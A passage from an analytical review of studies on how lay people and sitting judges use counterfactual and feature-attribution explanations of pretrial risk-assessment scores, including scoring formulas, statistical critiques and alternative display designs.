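- Selective counterfactuals: the score and three instances in which only age, prior convictions and the level of the charge could change.
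- Complete attribution: the score and two lists, ordered by SHAP value, of the features that raised it and those that lowered it.
- Selective attribution: the score and only the top feature from each list.

Every counterfactual instance fell on the other side of the model's high-risk threshold. Ibrahim and colleagues chose the three features for the selective version because they thought these carried more weight in the PSA, although the PSA does not factor in whether the current charge is a felony.

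### Scoring a prediction

The measures come from earlier work on pretrial advice. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* set three standards for people who use a model's predictions. They should predict more accurately with the model than without it. They should be able to judge their own accuracy and the model's, and rely on the model accordingly. They should also use it without racial or other bias. Ibrahim and colleagues added a fourth standard, that explanations should encourage the right amount of trust, convey useful information and help people correct errors and bias.

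Accuracy starts from the Brier score of a single prediction:

$$\text{Brier score} = (f - o)^2$$

Here $f$ is the forecast as a probability, so an answer of 7 counts as 0.7. The outcome $o$ is 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 if not. A low Brier score is good, so Green and Chen subtract it from 1 and average the result over all $N$ of a person's predictions. This is the prediction score:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - (f_i - o_i)^2\right)$$

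An answer of 7 earns 0.91 if the defendant reoffends and 0.51 if he does not. An answer of 5 earns 0.75 either way.

The gain compares a group's improvement with the improvement it could have made by copying the model:

$$\text{Gain}_t = \frac{S_t - S_B}{S_R - S_B}$$

$S_t$ is the group's average prediction score, $S_B$ is the average score of the group without advice, and $S_R$ is the model's average score. A gain of 0 means that the advice did not help, and a gain of 1 means that the group did as well as the model.

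Influence measures reliance, or how far a person's prediction moves towards the model's:

$$I = \frac{p - b}{r - b}$$

Suppose the average prediction for a defendant is 40% ($b$) in the group without advice, and the model's prediction is 70% ($r$). If a participant sees the model's prediction and answers 55% ($p$), the influence is 0.5. Green and Chen leave out cases where $r$ and $b$ differ by less than five percentage points, because dividing by a tiny difference produces extreme values. The measure is also unreliable for a single prediction, since this participant might have answered 55% without any advice. Averaging over many people and cases reduces this problem.

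### No gain in accuracy from explaining

Ibrahim and colleagues report the scores and gains of the five groups that had advice. They do not give the score of the group without advice, but it follows from the unexplained-advice group's gain:

$$0.56 = \frac{0.76 - S_B}{0.80 - S_B}$$

Multiplying out gives $0.44\,S_B = 0.312$, so $S_B$ is about 0.709. The gain of the diverse counterfactual group should then be (0.75 − 0.709) / (0.80 − 0.709) = 0.45, which is what the researchers report. For the other groups, the same calculation differs from the reported gains by up to 0.04, because the published scores have only two decimals.

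| Group | Prediction score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.71 (derived) | 0 |
| Unexplained advice | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Complete attribution | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Selective attribution | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Model alone | 0.80 | 1 |

Every group with advice did better than the group without it but worse than the model. No explanation made people significantly more accurate than the score alone did, and all four gains were slightly smaller than with the score. With roughly 93 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely given these figures.

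The scores are less impressive than they look, since anyone who answered 5 for all 30 defendants would have scored 0.75. People without advice did worse than that. The wording of the question may partly explain this, because it asked about crime before trial, while ProPublica's data cover arrests over two years. In the national data that Green and Chen used, only 15% of released defendants were rearrested before trial. A participant who took the question literally and answered 2 for everyone would score 0.69 if 45% of the defendants counted as reoffenders. The model was trained on the two-year data, so its advice may have helped partly by correcting a misunderstanding that the question created. All five groups with advice had the same chance to correct it, so the misunderstanding cannot explain why the explanations added nothing.

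### Earlier experiments on pretrial advice

Other researchers had already found that lay people improve with a risk score but remain worse than the model. In their first experiment, reported in *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people to estimate the risk that a defendant would be arrested or miss court before trial. The average score was 0.756 without advice and 0.786 with it, against 0.807 for the model. The advice therefore closed about 0.59 of the gap to the model, close to the 0.56 for unexplained advice in the later experiment. Influence averaged 0.61, so people gave the model slightly more weight than their own judgement.

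The pretrial part of Green and Chen's second experiment, in *The Principles and Limits*, had 1,156 participants. Unexplained advice produced a gain of 0.46, and listing the features behind the prediction did not increase it. The gain was 0.60 when people had to make their own prediction before seeing the model's, but only 0.01 when they were told after each case what the defendant had done. Many people responded to this feedback by moving their answers towards 0% or 100%, which the Brier score penalizes heavily when they are wrong. Feedback therefore does not always help people use advice, although Berger and colleagues found better results in studies that combined feedback with explanations.

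In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked 103 participants to predict, yes or no, whether the defendants in 50 cases from the COMPAS data would reoffend. After each prediction, participants saw the advice of a model that was right 68% of the time and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 61.6%. They changed 390 of 5,150 predictions, partly because 72% of their initial predictions already agreed with the model.

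In further tests by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, with 20 people for each version, paying participants for accurate predictions did not make them more responsive to the advice, but paying them for following it did. Ibrahim and colleagues paid everyone a flat $2.40, while Green and Chen paid a bonus for accuracy. The first result suggests that this difference may not matter much.

### Usefulness ratings and confidence

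Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment rated from 1 to 5 how useful the explanations had been to them. The average was 3.21, except in the selective counterfactual group, where it was 2.85. Unlike the participants in the Italian rent survey, they had used the explanations for 30 cases before rating them. Even so, people who gave higher ratings did not predict significantly better than others in their group, so the ratings did not show whom the explanations had helped.

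With groups of this size, only correlations above about 0.2 are statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a weak link between usefulness ratings and accuracy. The ratings matched the gains somewhat better when groups were compared, since selective counterfactuals had both the lowest rating and the lowest gain. This is some reason to ask users which version of an explanation they dislike, though a single match could easily be a coincidence.

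More confident participants were not significantly more accurate either, although people in every group were, on average, between "moderately" and "very" confident in their own predictions. Participants also could not tell how well they had done compared with others. In Green and Chen's first experiment, more confident people predicted slightly worse. A judge who reports that an explanation made her more confident may therefore be no better at predicting who will reoffend.

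### Cases where the model was wrong

Diverse counterfactuals did stand out in two of the analyses. Each participant saw a different selection of the 300 defendants chosen for the experiment, so the model was more accurate for some participants than for others. The diverse counterfactual group was the only one in which people's ratings of the model's accuracy significantly matched how accurate it had been for them. It was also the only group to predict significantly better than the unexplained-advice group when the model had wrongly rated a reoffender as low risk or a non-reoffender as high risk.

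Both results would be desirable in an aid for judges, but the evidence for them is weak. The result about judging the model's accuracy comes from a set of 25 tests, with five measures in each of five groups. On one measure, people in all five groups relied more on the model when it was more accurate. This included the group with no explanation, so explanations cannot account for this. Only two of the other 20 tests were significant. One was the result for diverse counterfactuals, and the other was that people with complete attributions could judge how fair the model was. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, 20 tests would produce two or more significant results about a quarter of the time.

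Ibrahim and colleagues mention no correction for multiple tests. They report the p-value for judging accuracy only as below 0.05, while a simple correction for 20 tests would require it to be below 0.0025. The result for cases where the model was wrong is more credible because it is one of only four comparisons. But four independent tests still have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive, and the researchers do not report the size of the improvement.

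Correcting for multiple tests can change which results count as significant. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 lay people to decide on parole for people with criminal histories from the COMPAS data. The participants made some decisions alone, some with AI advice, and some with advice and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. After the researchers corrected for 12 tests, three results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.04 were no longer significant.

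The correction left at least one problem. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the charts, and the average gap that chance produces between two groups of defendants shrinks as the number of cases grows. The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 24.5 points to 17.2 and then 11.0. If the first gap were entirely due to chance, doubling the number of cases each time would reduce it to about 17.3 and then 12.2. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation before the study that the unequal numbers would not matter, but the published gaps closely fit the chance explanation.

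Even if diverse counterfactuals help when the model is wrong, they may do so by making people doubt it in general. The group's overall score was slightly below that of the unexplained-advice group, so any improvement when the model was wrong must have come with a loss when it was right. Suppose the model gives a defendant an 8 and a participant answers 6. If the defendant does not reoffend, the participant earns 0.64 instead of the 0.36 for copying the model. If he does reoffend, the participant earns 0.84 instead of 0.96. When the model is well calibrated, eight in ten defendants with this score reoffend, so answering 6 instead of 8 lowers the average from 0.84 to 0.80. The therapists in Lee and Chew's study seem to have become more doubtful in the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues could have tested this by comparing how much the model influenced participants when it was right and when it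 was wrong, but they do not report that comparison.

An earlier experiment also makes the favourable reading less likely. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) asked 782 people to predict reoffending in 32 tasks. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction with either no explanation or one of four kinds, and then gave a final answer. Counterfactuals did not seem to help people judge when to trust the model. Explanations of how much each feature contributed met more of the researchers' aims, and the results again favoured them in *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a longer report with three experiments.

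Ibrahim and colleagues argue that because only diverse counterfactuals helped people when the model was wrong, some types of explanation could make inaccurate or unfair predictions look legitimate. That danger is real, but this result is weak evidence for it. To show that an explanation disguises errors, the researchers would need to find that people who saw it did worse on those errors than people who got the model's advice without an explanation. They report only that three of the explanations brought no significant improvement.

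### What participants complained about

Fewer than half of the participants answered the optional questions at the end, but their comments help explain the low gains. Those who had seen counterfactuals made more, and more specific, complaints than those who had seen attributions. One participant found the counterfactuals irrelevant because they showed him "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why". Another began to ignore them because of "really high numbers of other convictions or weird crimes" and extreme differences in age. People in the selective group objected to the emphasis on age, although participants in every group often said they had considered age themselves.

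The complaint about extreme changes is partly about the search method, which generated instances at random. A method that searched more thoroughly for small changes might have received better ratings and led to better predictions, but it would not have satisfied the person who wanted to know why the model gave the actual score. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest combining counterfactuals with attributions for such people.

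Some participants' comments describe counterfactuals working as intended. One participant noticed that more juvenile misdemeanour charges would have lowered a defendant's score. That is a good reason to doubt the score, and an attribution might not have revealed it. Another participant gave lower risk estimates to defendants just short of the age at which the model's rating would change.

Other participants looked for racial bias. One thought the model had given different scores to defendants who differed only in race, which was impossible because race was not an input. Another assumed that any algorithm would be racist to some degree and tended to lower its scores for African-American defendants. Overall, participants adjusted the model's scores downwards more for black defendants than for white ones. The difference was 0.15 points on the ten-point scale when the advice came without an explanation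 and 0.59 with diverse counterfactuals. In both of Green and Chen's experiments, participants had instead adjusted towards higher risk for black defendants. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people had since become more aware of algorithmic bias. But no explanation significantly reduced the gap between black and white defendants in how often participants wrongly predicted reoffending.

### From lay predictions to release decisions

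Mechanical Turk workers do not make real release decisions, and the comparisons of lay people with therapists and physicians give little reason to expect judges to use advice as lay people do. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues nevertheless defend testing lay people. Judges differ in whether they already use a risk tool, which cases they know and how their communities feel about detention, and researchers could mistake the effects of these differences for an effect of the advice. Randomly assigning judges to groups would solve most of this problem, but it would require far more judges than researchers can usually recruit.

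A judge deciding on release must also weigh the predicted risk against the defendant's liberty and decide which conditions, if any, would be enough. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that more accurate predictions may not lead to better decisions if a tool makes people focus on risk at the expense of other goals. A study that collects only predictions cannot detect this shift in focus.

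The problem remains if researchers ask for a decision but score it as a prediction. Daish and colleagues asked participants whether they would grant parole, but counted a refusal as correct whenever the person had gone on to reoffend, however minor the offence. By that standard, participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. If a judge released someone accused of shoplifting, knowing that he might well steal again, and he did, this scoring would count her decision as wrong even though many of her colleagues would defend it.

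The record of who reoffended is imperfect too. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and some people are arrested for crimes they did not commit. ProPublica matched scores to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in about 4% of a random sample. If police arrest black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the data will overstate the difference in reoffending. The participant who lowered the scores of African-American defendants may then have been closer to the truth about their conduct in some of the cases that worsened his Brier score.

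## How sitting judges responded to counterfactuals

Few researchers have watched a judge use a counterfactual explanation. In a study published in October 2022, Yacoby and colleagues recruited eight state court judges, four from a Mountain state and four from the Southwest. The judges averaged 16.4 years on the bench and already used the PSA at work. Each spent about an hour on Zoom, thinking aloud while deciding an average of 4.4 cases. The judges took some time to understand the counterfactuals, and once they did, they did not change any decisions because of them.

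### Two boxes of edits

The researchers based their cases on 500 real ones from a county in Iowa. They kept only men charged with non-violent crimes, invented names and dates, and chose cases in which single edits led to stricter recommendations, milder ones or both. Each set of cases included two defendants who differed only in name and race. The researchers report no comparison between the two, and eight judges are far too few to test for bias.

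The judges began with a tutorial and comprehension questions. For each defendant, they then saw the charge, the risk factors, the PSA scores and a recommended release option, from A (no conditions) to F (no release). They talked through the case and chose an option. A button then revealed the counterfactuals, and the judges could change their choice.

The counterfactuals appeared in two red boxes. The left box listed every edit that would, on its own, make the recommendation less restrictive, and the right box listed those that would make it more restrictive. The tutorial used a fictional defendant, Jay McGrath, who had been arrested for public intoxication and had missed at least two court dates in the past two years. The model recommended option D, face-to-face contact every two weeks.

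| Box | Edit to McGrath's profile | New recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Left | One recent missed court date instead of two or more | B: one phone contact a month |
| Left | No earlier sentence to incarceration | C: one face-to-face contact a month |
| Right | Aged 21 or 22 instead of 23 or older | E: electronic monitoring or home detention |
| Right | A charge pending at the time of the offence | F: no release |

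For one comprehension question, judges had to say whether the model would have recommended B if McGrath had never been sentenced to incarceration. Half the judges got this wrong at first, apparently because they read the line above the right one. Those judges all got it right on the second try, but it was a true-or-false question, so only one answer was left.

A bigger weakness was that the questions tested only whether a judge could find what the model would recommend for an altered profile. A judge who mistakenly believed that McGrath's real profile had changed would give the same answers, so a perfect score could not rule out this mistake, which all eight judges then made.

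### From real changes to irrelevant ones

When the judges saw the first counterfactuals, they mistook them for new facts about the defendant. One judge, P8 in Yacoby and colleagues' study, saw an edit from two missed court dates to one and asked whether that was now the man's record. The judges almost always updated their decisions to match. Changes to pending charges bothered them most because they wanted to know what the new charge was. The counterfactuals did not specify the charge because the PSA treats all pending charges alike.

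The two boxes added to the confusion because, if both described real changes, the defendant's record had become both better and worse. P2 asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" P1 saw no way to answer for both boxes and declared an impasse. P3 wondered whether all the changes in a box had happened together.

Once the researchers explained that the edits were hypothetical and showed how the model worked, the judges stopped considering them. P6 gave the reason that became the paper's title: "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" P8 also kept the original decision, but said the counterfactuals left him or her "more firmly convinced I was right". A questionnaire would have recorded that as a gain in confidence, although P8 had learned nothing new about the defendant.

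The finding that counterfactuals changed no decisions therefore depends on a researcher having been there to correct the judges. P4 discovered the mistake partway through and said, "I don't know what I put in response to the other ones." In court, nobody would have pointed it out. Yacoby and colleagues warn that a judge who detained someone because of a conviction he did not have would probably violate his right to due process. With this display and no one to explain it, I would expect counterfactuals to change quite a few decisions because judges would misread them.

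The researchers tried to fix the problem after the first four judges. In that round they explained what the counterfactuals were but didn't suggest how to use them, to avoid influencing the judges. In the second round they gave a live presentation, stopped to have the judges explain the material back to them, and suggested uses. For example, a judge who thought there was a good excuse for a missed court date could look up what the model would recommend with one fewer missed date.

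The second group asked more questions and understood the idea faster, and all four judges could summarise it. But they misread the edits in the actual cases, and ignored them after the misreading was corrected. The two groups came from different states, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the training. But judges in both groups ended up not using the counterfactuals, so a slightly better tutorial would probably not have been enough.

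### The exception

P4 was the only judge to say when a counterfactual might matter. The researchers asked what would happen if one edit moved the recommendation by several steps, for example from B to E. P4 said this would raise doubts about "the underlying math" and prompt questions about why the PSA was so sensitive. This is close to the use the researchers had in mind.

However, P4 also said that such a jump would cause concern that the original recommendation was "not restrictive enough". By that reasoning, a defendant could get stricter conditions because someone with a worse record would have got them. A large jump is a reason to trust the recommendation less, but it does not show whether the recommendation is too strict or too lenient. P4 may never have seen a jump that large, since in McGrath's case and two others printed with the study, no edit moves the recommendation by more than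 two steps.

The other use P4 described seems more promising. If an old missed court date was changing the model's recommendation, and the defendant had since been through treatment and turned his life around, P4 could imagine checking what the model would recommend without that entry. P4 would do this in court, where lawyers can supply the background, and not when deciding on paper. P4 described this use only after the researchers had raised the idea of disregarding unimportant factors, and did not try it for any of the study's defendants.

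### But-for reasoning

Judges know counterfactuals from law school. First-year students learn to ask, in a negligence case, whether the plaintiff would still have been harmed if the defendant had acted more reasonably, which lawyers call but-for causation. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that this training led the judges to assume at first that the changes on the screen were real, and then to see no legal use for them. On their account, legal counterfactuals vary what a party did, while the edits on the screen varied who the defendant was, or at least a past that he could no longer change.

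The researchers' second example does not fit this account. In many employment discrimination cases, the court asks whether a manager would have made the same decision if the plaintiff's race or gender had been different. That question changes a trait of the plaintiff but no one's conduct. It tests the manager's decision-making in the same way that the edits to McGrath's profile test the model.

So judges do know this kind of reasoning, but they use it when the decision-maker is the one accused. In the study, nobody had accused the model of anything. The judges were asked whether to release a defendant, and they repeatedly said that their job was to decide about him. This explanation seems more plausible to me than a general difficulty with imagining a person with different characteristics.

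Neither version has had a proper test. If legal training causes the misreading, people without it should make the mistake less often, but Yacoby and colleagues did not study such a group. Some lay people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment used counterfactuals to find fault with the model. That fits the theory, but the evidence comes from optional comments, and nobody counted how many participants misread the edits.

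The judges' working routine might explain the misreading without reference to their legal training. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts. One said she may not have the full criminal history when she has to decide. Judges who are used to incomplete records could easily mistake a list of "changes" for corrections to the file.

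### The display

The wording on the screen encouraged the same mistake. The left box was headed "Changes Resulting in a Less Restrictive Model Recommendation". The instructions described the counterfactuals as versions of the defendant that "aren't true but could be true". After showing the boxes, the survey asked judges for a second release decision in light of "this additional information". People asked the same question twice will naturally look for something that has changed. The text stressed that the edits were hypothetical and that the defendant was the same, but the judges evidently gave more weight to the other cues.

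Researchers would need to vary the display to find out how much of the confusion it causes. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people misread explanations of an applicant's AI score, has a suitable design. Participants see three explanations one at a time, then all three together in a dashboard, and then get further explanations through a conversation. The researchers can check at each stage which misunderstandings remain.

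The display also didn't explain a score that one judge questioned. P8 objected when a young man with no criminal history got a new-arrest score of 2 instead of 1, and seemed to think that the score counted charges. The PSA had actually added points for his age. A counterfactual about age would have shown this, but the boxes listed only edits that changed the recommendation. In one of the study's sample cases, a man of 20 or younger with no record already has recommendation A, the mildest option, so his left box contains no edits.

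A poor display explains the judges' initial confusion better than it explains why they lost interest after the researchers had cleared up that confusion. The judges may have wanted a different kind of explanation. A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown said that when he sees a high score, he looks for the situation that produced it. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 Pennsylvania judges about a sentencing tool, and over half would have preferred different information from what it provided. One request was "Show me the math", which the PSA's points table would satisfy directly and a list of edits only indirectly.

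### Little reliance to adjust

A counterfactual about a model can change a judge's decision only if the judge was using the model. Several of the eight judges said they paid it little attention. P7 reported never looking at the recommendations in court and considered the PSA invalid for domestic violence cases. P5 reported often holding people accused of sexual offences despite a recommendation to release them.

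The judges looked first at the charge, particularly whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour. The PSA does not use that distinction as an input, so none of the edits could include it. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* describes a similar pattern. When judges depart from a recommendation, it is often because they penalise criminal history and the grade of the charge more heavily than the tool does.

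Other judges relied on the PSA. P2 accepted recommendations at either extreme and looked more closely at those in the middle. P4 followed the recommendation when it was close to their own view, for consistency. P3 had understood from training that judges should defer to the PSA while officials evaluated it. One of the researchers had attended that training and heard a weaker message, that officials couldn't evaluate the tool if judges never followed it.

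Even a judge who relies on the recommendation might lower her reliance without changing her answer. Number the options from 1 for A to 6 for F. Suppose a judge would choose B on her own, the model recommends D, and she gives the two equal weight:

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3$$

She chooses C. A counterfactual then makes her doubt the model, and she halves its weight:

$$0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 4 = 2.5$$

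This is midway between B and C, so she could reasonably stay with C. On a scale with only six options, trust can fall without the rating changing.

The judges might also have been reluctant to abandon a decision they had just announced. That reluctance cannot be the full explanation, because the same judges readily revised their decisions while they believed the facts had changed. Still, it is easier to change your mind because of new facts than because you now think you trusted a tool too much.

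### Paper cases and real hearings

How judges decide cases on paper may be a poor guide to how they decide in court. Ebbesen and Konecni (1975), in *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, gave 18 San Diego judges eight robbery cases each and asked what bail they would set. The judges set bail about $1,100 higher for defendants with weak ties to the area than for those with strong ties. They also set it higher when the defendant had a criminal record and when the prosecutor had recommended more. The defence lawyer's recommendation made no significant difference.

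The researchers then sent observers to real bail hearings before five of the same judges and analysed 106 cases. Local ties and criminal record had no independent effect on the judges' decisions, which followed the two lawyers' recommendations, chiefly the prosecutor's. When deciding cases on paper, the judges had acted roughly in line with the law's aims, perhaps because they knew that someone was studying them.

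The study of counterfactuals included no lawyers, so it left out the most likely way for a counterfactual to influence a hearing. A defence lawyer could argue that a single doubtful entry had pushed the recommendation from B to D, and a judge might listen to that argument even if she would skip the same information when it appeared in a box. Robson observed pretrial hearings and interviewed lawyers for *Risk Roulette* (2024). She criticises research that treats a judge's use of a risk tool as a matter of individual attitude and ignores the laws and procedures that shape it.

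Lack of time could easily be a further obstacle to using counterfactuals in real hearings. People who work in the courts Esthappan studied said that a pretrial hearing most often takes five minutes. Yacoby and colleagues' judges had more time per case and still found no use for the edits, so lack of time is unlikely to explain their response.

### What judges say about their own decisions

Think-aloud studies depend on people knowing how they decide and being willing to say so. Yacoby and colleagues point out that people are bad at describing their own thinking, and that judges may play down a tool's influence to protect their independence. A judge also has reason to deny using a counterfactual, because it would sound improper to say that a hypothetical conviction had affected a defendant's release.

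There is good evidence that risk tools influence judges more than some judges admit. In 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges already had the state's risk scores, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could estimate the effect of the recommendation separately from that of the score. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants close to the cut-off for high risk.

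Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame judges face if things go wrong. Few judges would volunteer this, but one in Esthappan's study came close, saying he sometimes used the risk score to justify a decision that the victim opposed.

Other research suggests that judges use less information than they claim. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* found that, in two courts, a simple rule based on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided predicted bail decisions better than a model based on due process. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe American trademark cases in which federal judges claimed to apply tests with up to thirteen factors but seemed to use only two. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that small formulas could capture most bail decisions by magistrates in Harris County, Texas, although the magistrates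 sometimes differed sharply from one another over similar defendants.

But judges sometimes describe their own behavior accurately. Nearly all the judges Pruss interviewed said they ignored the sentencing tool, and official data supported them. The tool was supposed to influence when judges ordered a background report on the defendant, but the rate of orders did not change as intended after its introduction. Many judges did not know where on the form to find the recommendation.

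In the counterfactual study, the judges' choices are a partial check on what they said. They picked an option before and after seeing the edits, so any change within a case would have shown up. But the comparison would miss anything they learned and applied to later cases. For instance, after seeing how a pending charge affects McGrath's recommendation, a judge might give the next recommendation less weight from the start. Detecting that would require a second group of judges who never saw counterfactuals.

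Thinking aloud can also make people more careful than usual, as Buçinca and colleagues concluded. In this study, the researchers asked judges who repeatedly skipped a box why they had done so, whereas a judge in court could skip the counterfactuals without being questioned.

Eight judges is a small sample, and it supports some conclusions better than others. If three in ten judges would change a decision because of a counterfactual, a random sample of eight would include none of them about 6% of the time. If two-thirds of judges would misread the edits at first, all eight would do so only about 4% of the time. Misreading is therefore probably common among judges shown this display, but there could easily be a minority who would find the counterfactuals useful. The sample also wasn't random, because the researchers recruited the judges directly and through one another.

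### Studies since 2022

A limited search in December 2026 found no later study that tested explanations of a model's output on sitting judges. Pruss and Esthappan asked judges about risk tools already in use, without adding explanations to them. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench* reports focus groups with 12 British judges, including five justices of the UK Supreme Court, but the discussions were about AI in judicial work generally.

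The closest match is *The explanation dialogues*, which showed legal scholars several types of explanation in a questionnaire and followed up with interviews. One research question was whether their legal reasoning would change when the explained prediction was wrong. It would be useful to ask judges this, but scholars assessing whether an explanation complies with the law do not have to decide what happens to a defendant. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still find substantial gaps in knowledge of how judges respond to AI advice of any kind.

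The high usefulness ratings from Italian judges do not contradict the American results, because the Italian judges were rating a tool they imagined being able to consult, while the American judges had to use one. Some of the Italian judges may also have misread the counterfactuals as real changes to the tenant's circumstances. The survey did not include a way to check this.

### Whether the judges should have changed their minds

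A judge can reasonably leave a decision unchanged after seeing a counterfactual. The dates the researchers invented for McGrath put his arrest one month after his 23rd birthday, so the edit to his age shows how crude the model's age cutoffs are. It doesn't give a judge a reason to put him in home detention or release him without conditions.

The missed court dates are different. Suppose McGrath's record listed exactly two and his lawyer showed that one was a clerk's mistake. The left box would then show that the recommendation should have been B, and a judge who had chosen D because the model recommended it ought to reconsider. So P6's question has an answer, but only when there is some evidence that the edit is closer to the truth than the record is. The study gave the judges no such evidence about any of the defendants, so they had little reason to prefer one edit to another.

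*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed a field experiment with the PSA. The judges' decisions had better expected results than the tool's recommendations, unless one considers a bad outcome after release much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision. The recommendations may have been too strict. If so, judges were often right to resist them.

In another court, however, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges who beat the algorithm were much less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which are a poor predictor of whether someone will reoffend or miss court.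 Whether it is sensible to stick with one's own decision can therefore depend on the judge. Yacoby and colleagues could not tell which of their eight judges were right to do so, because they had no outcomes for their synthetic defendants.

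## Other ways to present and use counterfactuals in court

The eight American judges saw lists of edits they had not asked for, with no evidence that any of the edits was true. A different design could let the judge ask her own questions or set limits on the search for counterfactuals. It could also describe the model instead of an altered defendant, or add an explanation of the actual score. The counterfactuals could also go to the parties instead of the judge.

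### Letting the judge ask

A judge who types in a question herself is unlikely to mistake the answer for new information about the defendant. She can also ask only about the facts that matter to her, as P4 imagined doing with an old missed court date.

Take the 22-year-old on the invented points table, whose age and one missed court date give him 3 points and monthly contact. His lawyer says he missed the date because he was in hospital. The prosecutor says he has a pending charge that isn't in the file yet. The judge could ask:

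| Judge's question | Points | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What does the tool recommend on the current file? | 3 | Monthly contact |
| What if I excuse the missed date? | 2 | Monthly contact |
| What if I count the pending charge? | 4 | Home detention |
| What if I do both? | 3 | Monthly contact |

A display like the one Yacoby and colleagues used would answer only her question about the pending charge, and it would also show edits she had no reason to ask about. It leaves out edits that don't change the result, and it leaves out combinations of edits. The combination matters most here, because the hospital excuse makes no difference on the current file but keeps the man out of home detention if the pending charge is real.

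A judge who can choose which features to change may ask only the questions that suit her. If she worries about young defendants, for example, she could spend all her questions on age. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) let some lay people edit a defendant's features and watch the prediction of reoffending change, while others saw a fixed explanation. Those who could edit were more likely to find the AI's help useful but did not predict better. They were also more likely to name age and race as important, and less likely to pick out the features that mattered most to the model. They made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. Liu and colleagues suspect that the interactive version reinforced biases people already had.

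An interactive display usually gives people both more information and more control. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026), an experiment in Karlsruhe with 64 students of technical subjects. The students had half an hour to work out how a model used five features labelled only with letters. They could choose any of ten cases and request ten counterfactuals for it from a version of DiCE, as often as they liked.

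One group worked with fixed search settings. The software chose new settings at random each time for another group. The last group could use sliders to make each feature more or less likely to change, or to exclude it.

| Average | Fixed | Random | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases opened plus sets generated | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |
| Test of understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
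| Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

People with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they understood the model no better. They also found the work harder and more frustrating, and felt they understood less. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Based on the published figures, the 95% interval for the effect of user control runs from a loss of about 1.2 points on the test to a gain of about 0.6.

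This is a good reason not to give judges the controls of a search algorithm, but it is weaker evidence against letting them ask questions. The students could not enter an altered case and see the result; they could only influence which cases the software proposed. The features also meant nothing to them, so they had no dispute to settle. Kölmel and colleagues recommend guided controls and ready-made what-if prompts.

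They also cite an earlier experiment on student applications in which interactive explanations did improve understanding, though people took longer. They argue that part of the gain may have come from the extra information these explanations gave. That information would be a good reason for a judge to prefer the interactive version.

The Karlsruhe researchers could not test whether asking the question prevents the misreading, which is the main hope for judges. This is because they excluded the six people who failed an opening quiz on counterfactuals and the software.

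### Searching within limits the user sets

A judge might instead tell the software which features may change and let it find the counterfactual. For example, in User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanation (UFCE), the user sets a range for each feature, and the method looks for the closest altered case with a different output, changing up to three features. DiCE can accept similar limits.

*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in an online game. Players had a budget to spend on leaves from five plants, which they fed to an alien creature. Only three of the plants affected its health. After a failed attempt, players in two groups could press a help button for a suggestion from UFCE or DiCE, while a control group had no help. Of the 101 participants, 70 finished and passed the quality checks.

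Both groups that received suggestions scored higher than the control group and were better at naming the plants that mattered. UFCE players scored higher than DiCE players and reported using the suggestions more, but they were no better at naming those plants, and their usefulness ratings were not significantly higher (4.06 against 3.66 out of 5).

The comparison suggests that the choice of search method matters, but it cannot show that user input helps, because both methods used it. Relying on the suggestions was also bound to help in the game, because the model used to generate them determined whether the creature got healthier, whereas a risk assessment instrument does not determine whether a defendant returns to court.

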